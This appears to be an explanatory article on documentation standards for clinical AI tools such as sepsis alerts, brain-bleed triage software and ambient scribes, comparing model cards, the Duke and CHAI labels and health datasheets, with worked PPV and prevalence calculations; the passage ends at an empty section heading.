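# Documentation standards and governance checklists for clinical AI tools

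## What a clinical AI tool is and what documents come with it

A clinical AI tool is software that uses a model learned from data and whose output reaches staff during patient care. The model is a set of numerical rules that a computer has worked out from past examples, such as earlier patients' records, whereas programmers wrote the rules in older software by hand. Hospitals use these tools to warn of sepsis, flag urgent scans for radiologists and draft consultation notes. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, analysed an American Hospital Association survey and found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic health record (EHR) software in 2024. That figure includes billing and scheduling tools, so the share of hospitals using predictive AI in patient care may be a little lower. Adoption was 86% among hospitals in multi-hospital systems and 37%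 among independent hospitals.

The nurse who receives an alert usually did not help build the tool and cannot tell from the screen how often it is wrong. The manager who signs the contract cannot tell either. Documents exist to provide this missing information, and their necessary contents depend on what the tool does.

### Three kinds of tool

A risk score turns data from a patient's record into a number. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the EHR company Epic Systems, estimates the risk of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Version 2 uses age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medication, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is above the hospital's threshold. *Multicenter Prospective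 Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this version at four US health systems. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025.

Epic both built this tool and supplies the record system it runs in. This arrangement is common. ONC found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI got some of it from their EHR company, while 52% used tools from other vendors and 50% had built some themselves. The hospital decides whether to switch a score on. Two-thirds of hospitals reported that a dedicated AI committee was accountable for evaluating such tools, and three-quarters named more than one responsible body. The users are the doctors and nurses who receive the alerts.

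An image-triage device analyses each scan as it arrives and, if it detects signs of an urgent condition such as bleeding in the brain, notifies a clinician or moves the scan up the reading list. Under the US regulation for these devices, which FindLaw reproduces, the software does not mark a location on the image or remove any scan from the queue. Radiologists still read every scan as usual, but they can find urgent conditions sooner. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, cites one hospital deployment in which the median time to detecting a brain haemorrhage fell from 512 minutes to 19.

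The law treats this software as a medical device, so its builder is a manufacturer with duties to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews the software before any hospital can buy it. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) puts it in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry lists the route to market as a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA has invited comments on a petition to exempt triage software and some other radiology AI from that step under certain conditions. Imaging accounts for 1,039 of the more than 1,300 AI products on the FDA's list, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026).

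A generative note-writer, or ambient scribe, listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the visit note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. Dictation software writes down only what a clinician deliberately says to it. An ambient scribe also interprets, so it can omit a detail, attribute a remark to the wrong person or invent something, as *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns. Some scribes come from specialist vendors, including DAX and Abridge, which *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* covers, and Epic has built its own. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch-speaking cardiologists who tried Epic's scribe report that it turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, "plant care". They add that clinicians remain fully responsible for what they sign.

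Here too, the hospital decides whether to adopt the tool. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) assessed an AI scribe before wide deployment, using a questionnaire that the AI oversight committee at the University of California, Davis, helped write.

### How to measure whether a tool works

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its alerts that are correct.

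The Epic model at the University of Michigan illustrates all of these measures. In the study by Wong and colleagues, about 41 in every 1,000 hospital visits there involved sepsis. At a sensitivity of 60%, the tool flags 25 of those 41 and misses 16. Its specificity was 83%, so it wrongly flags about 163 of the other 959 visits. Of the 188 flagged visits, 25 involve sepsis, which gives a PPV of 13%. The researchers set the threshold at each health system to give a sensitivity of 60%, and the other figures differed between systems.

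| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold score for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best specificity in the group and still a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. The dependence is exact:

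PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, and it can vary widely within one emergency department. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, 38.4% of patients with major trauma had bleeding in the skull, compared with 9.6% of those with minor trauma. A triage device with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups would have a PPV of about 85% for major trauma and 49% for minor trauma. A PPV on a vendor's sheet therefore means little unless the sheet also gives the prevalence in the test population.

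Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcomes. If a tool assigns a 20% risk to each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should develop the condition. If only five do, the tool is badly calibrated, though it may still rank patients in the right order. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

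Local validation means testing a tool on the hospital's own patients, before or during use. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model shows why this matters. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside studies and found 0.65. Specialists consider local validation essential, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). In the 2024 survey that ONC analysed, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI said they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% said they had evaluated all or most of them. These figures are self-reported, and only about half of the hospitals contacted responded.

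Drift is a change in patients, data or practice that makes a tool perform differently than it did in testing. If the emergency department in the example above began to scan many more patients with minor falls, the PPV of its triage device would drop from 85% towards 49%, even though the software had not changed.

Drift can also come from the tool's own influence on staff. The sepsis definition that Wong and colleagues used counts a patient as infected when clinicians take a culture and give antibiotics within a set period. An alert may prompt those orders. Some flagged patients would then meet the definition because of the alert, making the tool look more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates at the four systems did not change significantly after version 2 arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. But all four were already running version 1 alerts, so the comparison cannot rule out an earlier effect.

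None of this applies well to note-writers, because a note, unlike an alert, is not simply right or wrong. Taylor and colleagues had physicians check 356 drafts for particular faults. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected in 5.3%. The vendor's own data also showed the share of words that physicians changed. About 15% of the drafts with such data were not edited. This figure is hard to interpret, because a physician may leave a draft unchanged after reading it carefully or without reading it.

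### The documents and their readers

Two of the documents in circulation come from computer science. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Machine learning datasets had no equivalent. The proposed datasheet is a series of questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. It is mainly for dataset creators, who should think through the questions before they collect any data, and dataset users, who need the answers to judge whether the dataset suits their task. Gebru and colleagues tried the questions out with product teams at two large technology companies and found that teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when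 these had their own section, so they moved those questions into the other sections.

The model card followed within months. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, describes it as a companion to the datasheet. The card covers the trained model in one or two pages, while the datasheet covers the data that went into it. The original card has nine sections.

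1. Model details: who built it, when, which version, what type of model.
2. Intended use, including uses that are out of scope.
3. Factors that may affect performance, such as patient group, equipment or setting.
4. Metrics, with the decision threshold.
5. Evaluation data.
6. Training data, in outline at least, where the full details are confidential.
7. Quantitative analyses, with results for each group and for combinations of groups.
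8. Ethical considerations.
9. Caveats and recommendations.

Model cards were meant mainly to show how a model performs for different groups. In the example card for a program that detects smiles in photographs, "smiling" verdicts were wrong much more often for older men than for other people, which an overall average would have hidden. Mitchell and colleagues intended the cards for many readers, including developers, purchasers, policymakers and the people a model affects. They acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on whoever writes it, and they doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading cards.

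The early formats suited technical readers best. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) observe that datasheets mainly serve machine-learning professionals and that frontline clinicians later got their own format, the "model facts" label of 2020. They argue that patients still lack one. Model cards for clinical tools have since added many fields to the original nine sections.

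The law requires device labelling. For image-triage software, the regulation reproduced by FindLaw requires the manufacturer to describe which patients the device suits, who should use it and what training they need, when it may fail, which scanners are compatible, and how to operate it. The label must also summarise the performance tests, with confidence intervals and results for relevant subgroups. Its readers are the clinicians who use the device and the hospital that buys it. A separate US rule required EHR companies to disclose a fixed list of facts about predictive tools until its repeal, effective 28 December 2026.

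TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for researchers, journal editors and reviewers, lists what a scientific article should contain when it presents or tests a prediction model. Barragán-Montero, Huet-Dastarac and colleagues (2026) point out in *AID-RT* that such guidelines make studies more transparent but do not serve deployment or routine clinical use.

A hospital checklist is a fixed set of questions or scores chosen by the hospital deploying the tool. The vendor or hospital staff supply the answers, and a committee uses them to decide whether to adopt, keep or stop using the tool. Ready-made versions exist, such as the assurance checklist from the Coalition for Health AI, a US industry and academic body. A checklist's usefulness depends on whether different people would fill it in the same way. Barragán-Montero and colleagues cite a test in which six reviewers applied two research checklists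 to ten radiotherapy papers and agreed no more often than expected by chance, largely because the wording was ambiguous. Those checklists were for articles, but vague questions would cause the same problem in a hospital committee.

### What the documents are for

A document can inform a tool's users, support a decision to buy the tool, or provide a record for later checks. A document that does one of these jobs well may do another badly.

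Someone in the middle of a shift needs a few facts that bear on the patient at hand. For example, version 2 of the Epic model gives no reliable prediction in the first hour of care unless a complete blood count is available. Wong and colleagues report that this applied to 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. A nurse who does not know about this limit may take the absence of an alert as a good sign.

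A buyer needs figures to compare products and predict how a tool will perform on the hospital's own wards. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, and the independent results were broadly in line with that. But a buyer could not have worked out from the AUROC that roughly seven in eight flagged visits at Michigan would be false alarms. To estimate that proportion, the buyer needs either the specificity at a stated threshold and the local prevalence, or a trial on the hospital's own patients.

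A record for later checks must be complete and, above all, include dates and version numbers. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still running the first version of the Epic model. At the same sensitivity, its PPV was 7% to 14%, compared with 13% to 26% for the second version. An auditor who finds a PPV of 13% in a hospital's files cannot judge it without knowing which version produced it. Complete records can also be long. Mitchell and colleagues envisaged a model card of a page or two, but the radiotherapy model card that Barragán-Montero and colleagues drew up has 198 fields, including a history of changes to the card itself.

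## What a model card for a clinical tool contains

Two US templates adapt the model card to patient care. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation published a one-page label for frontline clinicians in 2020. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published a longer card in 2024, mainly for the people who buy and oversee tools. Both have fields for a tool's identity, purpose, performance, limits and maintenance. They differ most in how much a hospital can learn from the performance figures.

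### Duke's Model Facts label

*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that estimated, at admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. The model had performed well in every test, and the team planned to use it to start palliative care and discussions about the goals of treatment earlier. The label began when someone asked whether the same score could decide who went to intensive care.

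A Microsoft Research model that predicted death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk, because hospitals had sent such patients to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the score to decide how much care to give could have withheld the treatment that kept these patients' death rate low. To guard against such misuse, Sendak and colleagues gave their "Model Facts" label two sections that articles about models rarely discuss, "Uses and directions" and "Warnings". The other parts are a header, a summary, the mechanism, validation and performance, and other information.

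The first label described Sepsis Watch, a Duke tool that estimates how likely an emergency patient is to develop sepsis. According to Duke Health, the tool's developers trained the model on 50,000 patient records. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation says the tool was first used in November 2018, in the emergency department of Duke University Hospital.

The sepsis label carried warnings against four things: using the model in settings where no one had evaluated it, using it after a patient's first episode of sepsis, using it in intensive care without further evaluation, and letting it assign treatment automatically. These warnings are specific enough to change what a doctor does with a particular patient, unlike a general reminder to use clinical judgement.

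Each hospital that adopts the tool also needs a new label with results from its own patients, much as doctors use local resistance data to choose antibiotics. Sendak and colleagues wanted a hospital committee to approve both the model and its label, as pharmacy committees do for medicines. They offered the layout as a starting point that still needed rigorous testing.

In January 2025 Duke issued version 2 of its Model Facts label. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* explains that the extra fields cover the 31 source attributes that US rules then required. The new template, Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Model Facts* (2025), has whole sections on fairness and on monitoring after launch. The table below lists its sections, with invented entries for a sepsis alert.

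| Section and main fields | Useful entry | Empty entry | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header: name, locale, version, approval date, last update, developer's contact details | "Version 2.1, Northside emergency department, updated 3 March 2026" | "Latest version" | Whether the label matches the software in use |
| Mechanism: outcome, output, target population, time of prediction, input data, training data, model type | "Risk of sepsis in the next 4 hours, recalculated hourly, adults only" | "Sepsis risk score" | How soon to act on a score, and for whom |
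| Validation and performance: prevalence, AUC, PPV and sensitivity for each group of patients tested | "Our patients, 2025: prevalence 4%, PPV 13% at 60% sensitivity" | "AUC 0.85" | Whether staff can cope with the false alarms |
| Fairness: steps taken during purchase, development, integration and upkeep | "Compared sensitivity by sex, age and ethnicity before launch; results attached" | "Fairness is a priority" | Whether to use the tool for every patient group |
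| Uses and directions: action prompted, benefits, intended user, whether the tool informs, augments or replaces judgement | "Nurse asks a doctor to assess the patient within 30 minutes" | "Supports clinical decisions" | What to do when an alert arrives |
| Warnings: risks, inappropriate settings, generalisability, "Discontinue use if" | "Discontinue if laboratory results stop reaching the model" | "Use with caution" | When to disregard the tool or switch it off |
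| Monitoring: checks on the model and on the action it prompts, criteria for updating each | "Informatics team reviews PPV monthly and investigates below 10%" | "Monitored regularly" | Who responds when performance falls |
| Other information: outcome definition, trials, funding, who did the external testing | "External test by a university with no stake in the product" | "Data on file" | How far to trust the evidence |

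Version 2 also separates the model from the intervention, which is whatever staff do in response to the model's output. A sepsis score can stay accurate while the response stops helping, perhaps because nurses have begun to dismiss the alerts, and a hospital that monitored only the score would miss this.

### Why a performance figure needs its population

Sendak and colleagues object to reporting the AUC (the AUROC of the previous section) to clinicians. It doesn't account for prevalence, and it doesn't help a doctor who has just received an alert decide what to do. PPV is more useful at the bedside, but it depends on the patient population as much as on the software.

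Take an alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and run it on 1,000 patients in each of two hospitals.

| | Hospital where 10% have sepsis | Hospital where 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| True alerts (80% of them) | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without sepsis | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 90 | 98 |
| All alerts | 170 | 114 |
| PPV | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% | 16 ÷ 114 = 14% |

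About half of the alerts at the first hospital are correct, while staff at the second answer seven alerts to find one patient with sepsis. A vendor could truthfully print the first hospital's result, "PPV 47%", on the card, and the second hospital would then plan its staffing on a figure more than three times its own PPV.

Duke's version 2 guards against this error by including prevalence as well as PPV for each group of patients. Its performance table has one row for the training patients, three for local tests (on past records, a different period and new patients), one for an external group and one for the target population. For Sepsis Watch, the external row could come from *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), which tested the model in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system.

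The table fixes the sensitivity at 60% for the PPV column, so that readers can compare tools. It has no column for specificity, but a hospital can recover it:

1 − specificity = [sensitivity × prevalence × (1 − PPV)] ÷ [PPV × (1 − prevalence)]

In the Epic sepsis results from Michigan, for example, prevalence was 4.1% and PPV was 13% at 60% sensitivity. These figures imply false alarms in about 17% of patients without sepsis, or a specificity of 83%, which matches what the researchers measured. A hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis can use that specificity and the same sensitivity to estimate a PPV of about 7%. This is only a first estimate, since specificity at that sensitivity ranged from 83% to 96% across the four health systems in that study, but a buyer can use it to decide whether a local trial is worth the effort.

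### CHAI's Applied Model Card and the Aidoc example

CHAI's *Who we are* lists 218 health systems as members and gives industry's share of the membership as 75%. The group that drafted the card included staff from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and the imaging-AI company Aidoc, and from Duke, the Mayo Clinic and other health systems. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source* reports that CHAI unveiled the draft in October 2024 and posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub in January 2025.

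The current version appears to be that draft, which CHAI (2024) numbered 0.1 and opened to public comment until 22 January 2025. In late November 2026, CHAI's *Applied Model Card* page, which introduces the format and CHAI's public registry of completed cards, still offered "current draft versions".

CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template* (2024) has a header and five blocks: uses and directions, warnings, "trust ingredients", key metrics and resources. CHAI's worked example is Aidoc's card for BriefCase-Triage for Intracranial Hemorrhage (ICH), software that flags suspected bleeding in the skull on CT scans. Aidoc revised the card after the first draft. CHAI stresses that the example is not an endorsement.

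The header lists the name, developer, contact details, release stage and date, version, countries of sale, regulatory approval and a summary. Without the version, readers can't tell which software the figures later in the card describe. Aidoc's first draft gave the version as "V2". The revised card gives "ICH-02-RT" and the FDA clearance number, K221240. A buyer can use these to find the FDA's summary of the tests and check that it covers the product on offer.

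CHAI asks for the intended use and workflow, the users, how to operate the tool, the patients it suits and the uses to avoid under uses and directions. Aidoc's draft described the users only as appropriately trained specialists. The revision lists emergency physicians, radiologists, neurosurgeons and three other specialties, so a hospital can decide who should receive the notifications. It also limits the tool to triage in people aged 18 and over. The field on data types requires scans from a scanner with at least 64 slices, in slices 0.625 to 5 mm thick, so a hospital with older equipment can rule the product out.

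The card's warnings got worse in revision. The draft warned that false alarms and missed bleeds could slow radiologists down, as could an outage once they depended on the software, but it did not mention harm to a patient whose bleed the software misses. The revised card drops these warnings and refers readers to a user guide, but the link leads to a login page. A good entry would name the kinds of bleed the software tends to miss and state how often it misses them, so that a department could decide which unflagged scans still need an early reading.

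Aidoc entered "None" under known biases on its model card. It explains elsewhere on the card that the image files contain no data on race, ethnicity or language, and that the racial mix of the test patients was unavailable. "Not tested by race" would have been accurate. A committee that reads "None" could skip a check that nobody has done.

The "trust ingredients" are the technical and organisational facts about the tool: its output, the type of model, any foundation model inside the product (a large general-purpose model on which developers build), the input and development data, work on bias, maintenance, security, funding and the people consulted during design. The data fields overlap with the datasheet, which the next section covers. On maintenance, CHAI's instructions call for a description of how and how often the tool is monitored, both in general and on local data, and how often the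 developer corrects problems. Aidoc reports that a team monitors the algorithm around the clock and lists what the team watches, including whether alerts are correct and data are complete. It gives no update schedule and no performance level at which it would step in or notify a customer. A hospital needs those details to decide how much monitoring to do itself, and a phrase such as "periodically retrains" does not provide them.

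The key metrics block has three columns: usefulness, fairness and safety. Each has space for the goal, result, interpretation, test type, test data and validation process, but the block has no separate field for prevalence. Aidoc's card reports 96.15% sensitivity and 94.83% specificity, with confidence intervals, from the company's test of the software on 220 scans from five US sites. Without a prevalence field, the card names PPV as a secondary measure but gives no value for it.

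A reader can work out how many test scans showed a bleed from the reported sensitivity and specificity. The two percentages are consistent with correct results on 100 of 104 scans with a bleed and 110 of 116 without, for a total of 220 scans. About 47% of the test scans therefore showed a bleed, and the positive predictive value (PPV) was 100 ÷ 106, or 94%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would be 67% in a department where 10% of scans show a bleed, and about 28% where 2% do. Including many bleeds in a test set is a sensible way to measure sensitivity, but alerts would be far less reliable in departments where bleeds are much less common.

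The fairness column lists no statistically significant difference by age, gender or location, but this is weak evidence of equal performance because there were only 104 bleeds. If half of the bleeds were in men and half in women, a difference in sensitivity of 96% versus 88% would not reach significance. A better entry would give the result and confidence interval for each group.

Aidoc reports notification speed in the safety column. Its software sent notifications in 33.5 seconds on average, compared with 267.6 seconds for an earlier device. Aidoc interprets this as a time saving over standard care, although the comparison is between two devices. It also measured the time only for bleeds the software found, so missed bleeds don't affect the average. The result helps a buyer choose between triage products but has little bearing on whether the product is safe.

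CHAI defines four types of test: internal, on patients from the same population as the training data; external, on a different population; local, on data from the same institution; and prospective, before real-world use. Aidoc wrote "Retrospective, blinded, multicenter study", which matches none of them. The card refers readers to the FDA summary for the methods. A buyer who reads only the card cannot tell whether the test hospitals also supplied training data, which would inflate the results.

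The resources block lists trials, publications, reimbursement and any need for patient consent. Aidoc entered "N/A" for clinical trials and linked to a collection of more than 100 publications. In its instructions, CHAI invites references on outcomes such as deaths and length of stay. One study of such outcomes, with its result stated, would help a buyer more than the whole collection.

CHAI has written guidance for particular kinds of tool, which could make the metrics more uniform. For sepsis tools, CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends reporting PPV at 90% sensitivity, while Duke's label reports it at 60%. Higher sensitivity usually means a lower threshold and more false alarms, so the same tool would tend to show a lower PPV on a CHAI card than on a Duke label. A buyer comparing one product's CHAI card with another's Duke label could therefore pick the wrong product.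 CHAI also recommends repeating the analysis without patients for whom an alert is of no use, such as those already on antibiotics. For most measures, though, the framework leaves blank the spaces for how often to monitor and whether the developer or the hospital should do it.

### What specialty cards add

A general template leaves the choice of measure to the developer, but specialists can be more exact. The CHAI template has no field for the decision threshold. The Radiological Society of North America's *Precise Image-level CT Localization of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, a card for a research model that also detects brain haemorrhage, has fields for both the threshold and the stage of work at which the model is used. If a hospital changes the threshold, the model's sensitivity and specificity also change, and the figures on the card no longer apply.

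The radiotherapy card by Barragán-Montero and colleagues goes much further, with 198 fields, 131 of them compulsory. About 30% of the fields apply to only one of three tasks: outlining organs and tumours, predicting radiation dose, or generating a synthetic CT scan from another kind of image. For an outlining tool, the proposed measures include the Dice score, which measures how much the software's outline overlaps with an expert's, and the Hausdorff distance, which measures the largest gap between the two. Each reported measure must include the mean, range and standard deviation. The range could show a clinic that a tool with a good average fails badly on some patients.

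The most practical addition is a repeatable section where each clinic records its own results. A radiotherapy department commissions new software by testing it on local data before using it on patients. The card presents these local results in the same form as the developer's, so staff can compare them line by line and decide whether to go ahead. If a clinic's section is empty, nobody has recorded a test there.

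Barragán-Montero and colleagues kept most vendors out until the fourth of five review rounds, so that clinicians and researchers could first settle what they wanted to know. Vendors then asked for looser requirements on contact details, model architecture and training data. The group made contact details and some of the architecture fields optional, but kept the scan settings of the training data compulsory. With this much detail, a completed card can easily exceed ten pages, and the group warns of information overload.

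Mental health tools need different fields because the patient may be the user. *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) proposes a label for products such as chatbots that support people with a mental illness. Its main criticism of the Duke and CHAI formats is that their metrics and jargon are too hard for typical clinicians and patients. The label's basic layer is written at a US sixth-grade reading level (about age 11 or 12), with technical details available separately for clinicians.

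The warnings on this label cover whether someone in crisis can safely use the product, whether its replies could put a user in danger, and where to turn when the product cannot help. A useful entry would be "Not for use in a crisis; call 988" (the US crisis line), rather than "Seek professional help if needed". Other fields cover whether the product is suitable for people with serious mental illness, whether it shares data with third parties, and whether a clinician can override its recommendations. A psychiatrist could use these fields to decide whether to recommend an app to a particular patient. Moon and colleagues have filled in the label only for an imaginary app for people with schizophrenia, and they have not yet formally tested the label. They also expect some developers to be unwilling to publish unfavourable answers.

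### Fields for generative tools

Sensitivity, specificity and PPV do not suit a drafted note, because one note can contain several errors and omissions. The software that drafts the note can change without any visible sign, and its output depends on written instructions as well as the model. A model card for a note-drafting tool therefore needs different entries for performance, version and configuration.

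CHAI's 2024 template has a field for foundation models and their versions, but it may be hard to fill in. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and could not obtain a version identifier for any of the scribes. They could only date the 565 notes, most to August 2026 and the rest to June. If a vendor changes the model in September, a hospital cannot tell from those dates whether the results still apply.

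Neither template has a field for the instructions that the developer or hospital gives the model, often called the prompt, though these can greatly change its output. Fox and colleagues used AI models to check possible errors in the notes, and tried two sets of instructions on the same model with the same evidence. The model confirmed 9.3% of the possible errors under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. The experiment tested checking software, but scribes also run on language models, so a hospital that edits its scribe's instructions should expect the notes to change. The draft *AI Transparency on FHIR*, from the health-data standards body HL7, has a document category called "AI Input Prompt". A good card entry would give the instructions themselves, or at least their version number and date, so that the hospital knows when to test again.

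Error and omission rates are the obvious replacement measures of performance. Fox and colleagues found at least one confirmed failure in 31.3% of notes. Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. The scribes worked without patient records, which a hospital's own system might supply. The failure rate was 24.8% after excluding invented identities and dates that a record would have prevented. Omissions appeared in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that Taylor and colleagues found when physicians checked their own drafts.

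These rates depend heavily on how failures are counted. In a sample of the notes, between 28% and 97% had a confirmed failure, depending on the standard that Fox and colleagues applied. Their headline figure comes from a strict standard, under which the checking models dismissed any possible error they could reasonably defend. Physicians who reviewed samples without knowing the verdicts agreed with 32 of 33 confirmed errors. One of the physicians judged nine dismissed errors to be real failures, so the strict count probably misses some. An entry such as "error rate 5%" is of little use unless the model card also gives what counted as an error, who or what did the checking, and how many notes they checked. With those details, a buyer can compare two scribes, preferably by running the same consultations through both.

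The same caution applies to quality scores. For tools that draft discharge summaries, CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends the PDQI-9, a nine-item questionnaire on note quality. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two raters' scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07). A single PDQI-9 average on a model card could therefore reflect the choice of raters more than the quality of the tool.

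In July, CHAI (2026) released a separate set of measures for ambient scribes. Its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* includes the share of notes with a clinically significant error, the number of potentially harmful errors per case, and how often notes omit social context or patients' concerns. It also compares speech recognition accuracy between groups of speakers and suggests corrective action when the gap in word error rates exceeds 10 percentage points. A hospital could use that threshold to decide whether to delay introducing a scribe in a clinic where many patients speak with an accent the software handles badly.

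CHAI presents its benchmarks as reference points, but some are questionable. For the share of notes with a significant error, it offers 26.3% as a comparison, but that figure is an average error rate across key elements of the notes. CHAI's *Ambient AI* adds that the measures come mainly from work on narrative notes and may not suit scribes that also draft orders.

CHAI recommends that hospitals and developers keep a record, for each visit, of the model version, the safety settings, the patient's consent and the clinician's sign-off. If a harmful error surfaces months later, investigators could use the record to establish which software wrote the note. A model card can't hold all these records, so it need only state that they exist and how long the hospital keeps them.

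*Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Laitinen Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a card that combines many of these elements. Its fields cover invented content, omissions, unsafe summaries, the events that trigger an update, and a plan to return to an earlier version. A "clinical boundary" section sets out who may use the model, at what point in their work, and what checks must follow. For a scribe, a good entry might read: "Drafts visit notes; the treating doctor corrects and signs each one; does not place orders." A hospital could configure the software's permissions from that entry. However, the worked example is a model that removes identifying details from synthetic notes and assigns diagnosis codes, so the fields for generated text remain untried.

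A scribe's card also needs more space for privacy than a sepsis card, because a scribe records conversations. CHAI reports that some vendors delete audio immediately while others keep it for about 90 days, and that vendors may keep transcripts for as little as seven days or indefinitely. A useful entry includes both retention periods and whether the vendor trains models on the recordings. CHAI advises hospitals to confirm these details in the contract or the software's settings before they let the tool record a patient.

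## How the data behind a tool are documented

A model card summarizes a tool's data in a few lines, and a datasheet describes the data in more detail. Developers can use one datasheet for every tool they build from the same records. A tool may also need several datasheets, because the patients in its training data can differ from those in its test data.

The original datasheet by Gebru and colleagues was for data of every kind. Two later projects deal with health data. A Google Research team adapted the datasheet into a longer questionnaire called Healthsheet (Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues, 2022, *Healthsheet*). *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the recommendations of STANDING Together, an international programme on diversity in health data. The recommendations list what the documentation should contain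 and leave the layout to the dataset's creators.

### What a health datasheet covers

The first entry is the reason the data were collected. Hospital staff keep records to look after patients, and the gaps in those records reflect that purpose. Clinical trial researchers may record ethnicity more completely, because they must fill in a form for each patient, but they leave out everyone who doesn't meet the eligibility criteria.

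The next entries cover who is in the data and who is missing. Rostamzadeh and colleagues worked with Floodlight, a multiple sclerosis dataset that patients supply through a smartphone app. Some people with the disease have a tremor or poor eyesight, which makes an app hard to use. A tool trained on such data could perform worst for the most disabled patients, and a count of participants would not reveal this. Where the data were collected also matters. One expert the team interviewed thought that data from US hospitals might suit a hospital in Canada or Britain but probably not one in Eritrea.

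A label is the answer attached to each patient's record that the model learns to predict. Some labels come from a definitive test, such as a biopsy for cancer. Others are proxies, or stand-ins calculated from the available data. Even a familiar diagnosis can be defined in more than one way. Another interviewee wanted to know whether a dataset defined a heart attack by blood test or by symptoms, because the definition can exclude women and ethnic minorities. If people assigned the labels, readers also need to know how many people did so, what guidelines they followed and how often they agreed.

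Dataset creators often change the data before releasing them. They may merge small ethnic groups into a broader category, or replace missing values with estimates (imputation). Both steps can introduce bias. For example, patients who cannot afford to travel to appointments have fewer test results, and filling the gaps with typical values could make these patients look healthier than they are.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not limit the use of records stripped of identifying details. A developer may therefore use data lawfully without the patients' consent, and the datasheet may be the only place a buyer can find out what the patients were told.

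The table compares the three sets of questions.

| Topic | General datasheet | Healthsheet additions | STANDING Together's requests to data holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why the dataset exists and who paid for it | Reasons for each new version; expertise and demographics of the creators | Purposes to avoid; competing interests |
| People | Subgroups, such as age and gender | Entry criteria, recruitment, languages, access for disabled people, and who recorded each demographic category | Groups known to be missing, and why; share of entries marked "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say" |
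| Label | Whether each record has one | Definitive or proxy; exact definition; who assigned it; level of agreement | Labels at high risk of bias, including proxies, and any attempt to reduce it |
| Gaps and changes | Information missing from individual records | Changes between versions; devices used to collect the data | Amount and causes of missing data, differences between groups, and method of filling gaps |
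| Consent | Whether the data are confidential | Whether patients know about and agree to the use of their demographic details | What patients were told, whether they consented, and which laws and approvals apply |
| Uses | Suitable and unsuitable tasks | Tasks that came with each version; guidance for anyone adding new labels | Permitted uses, licence and the body responsible for the data |

### Who shaped the health versions

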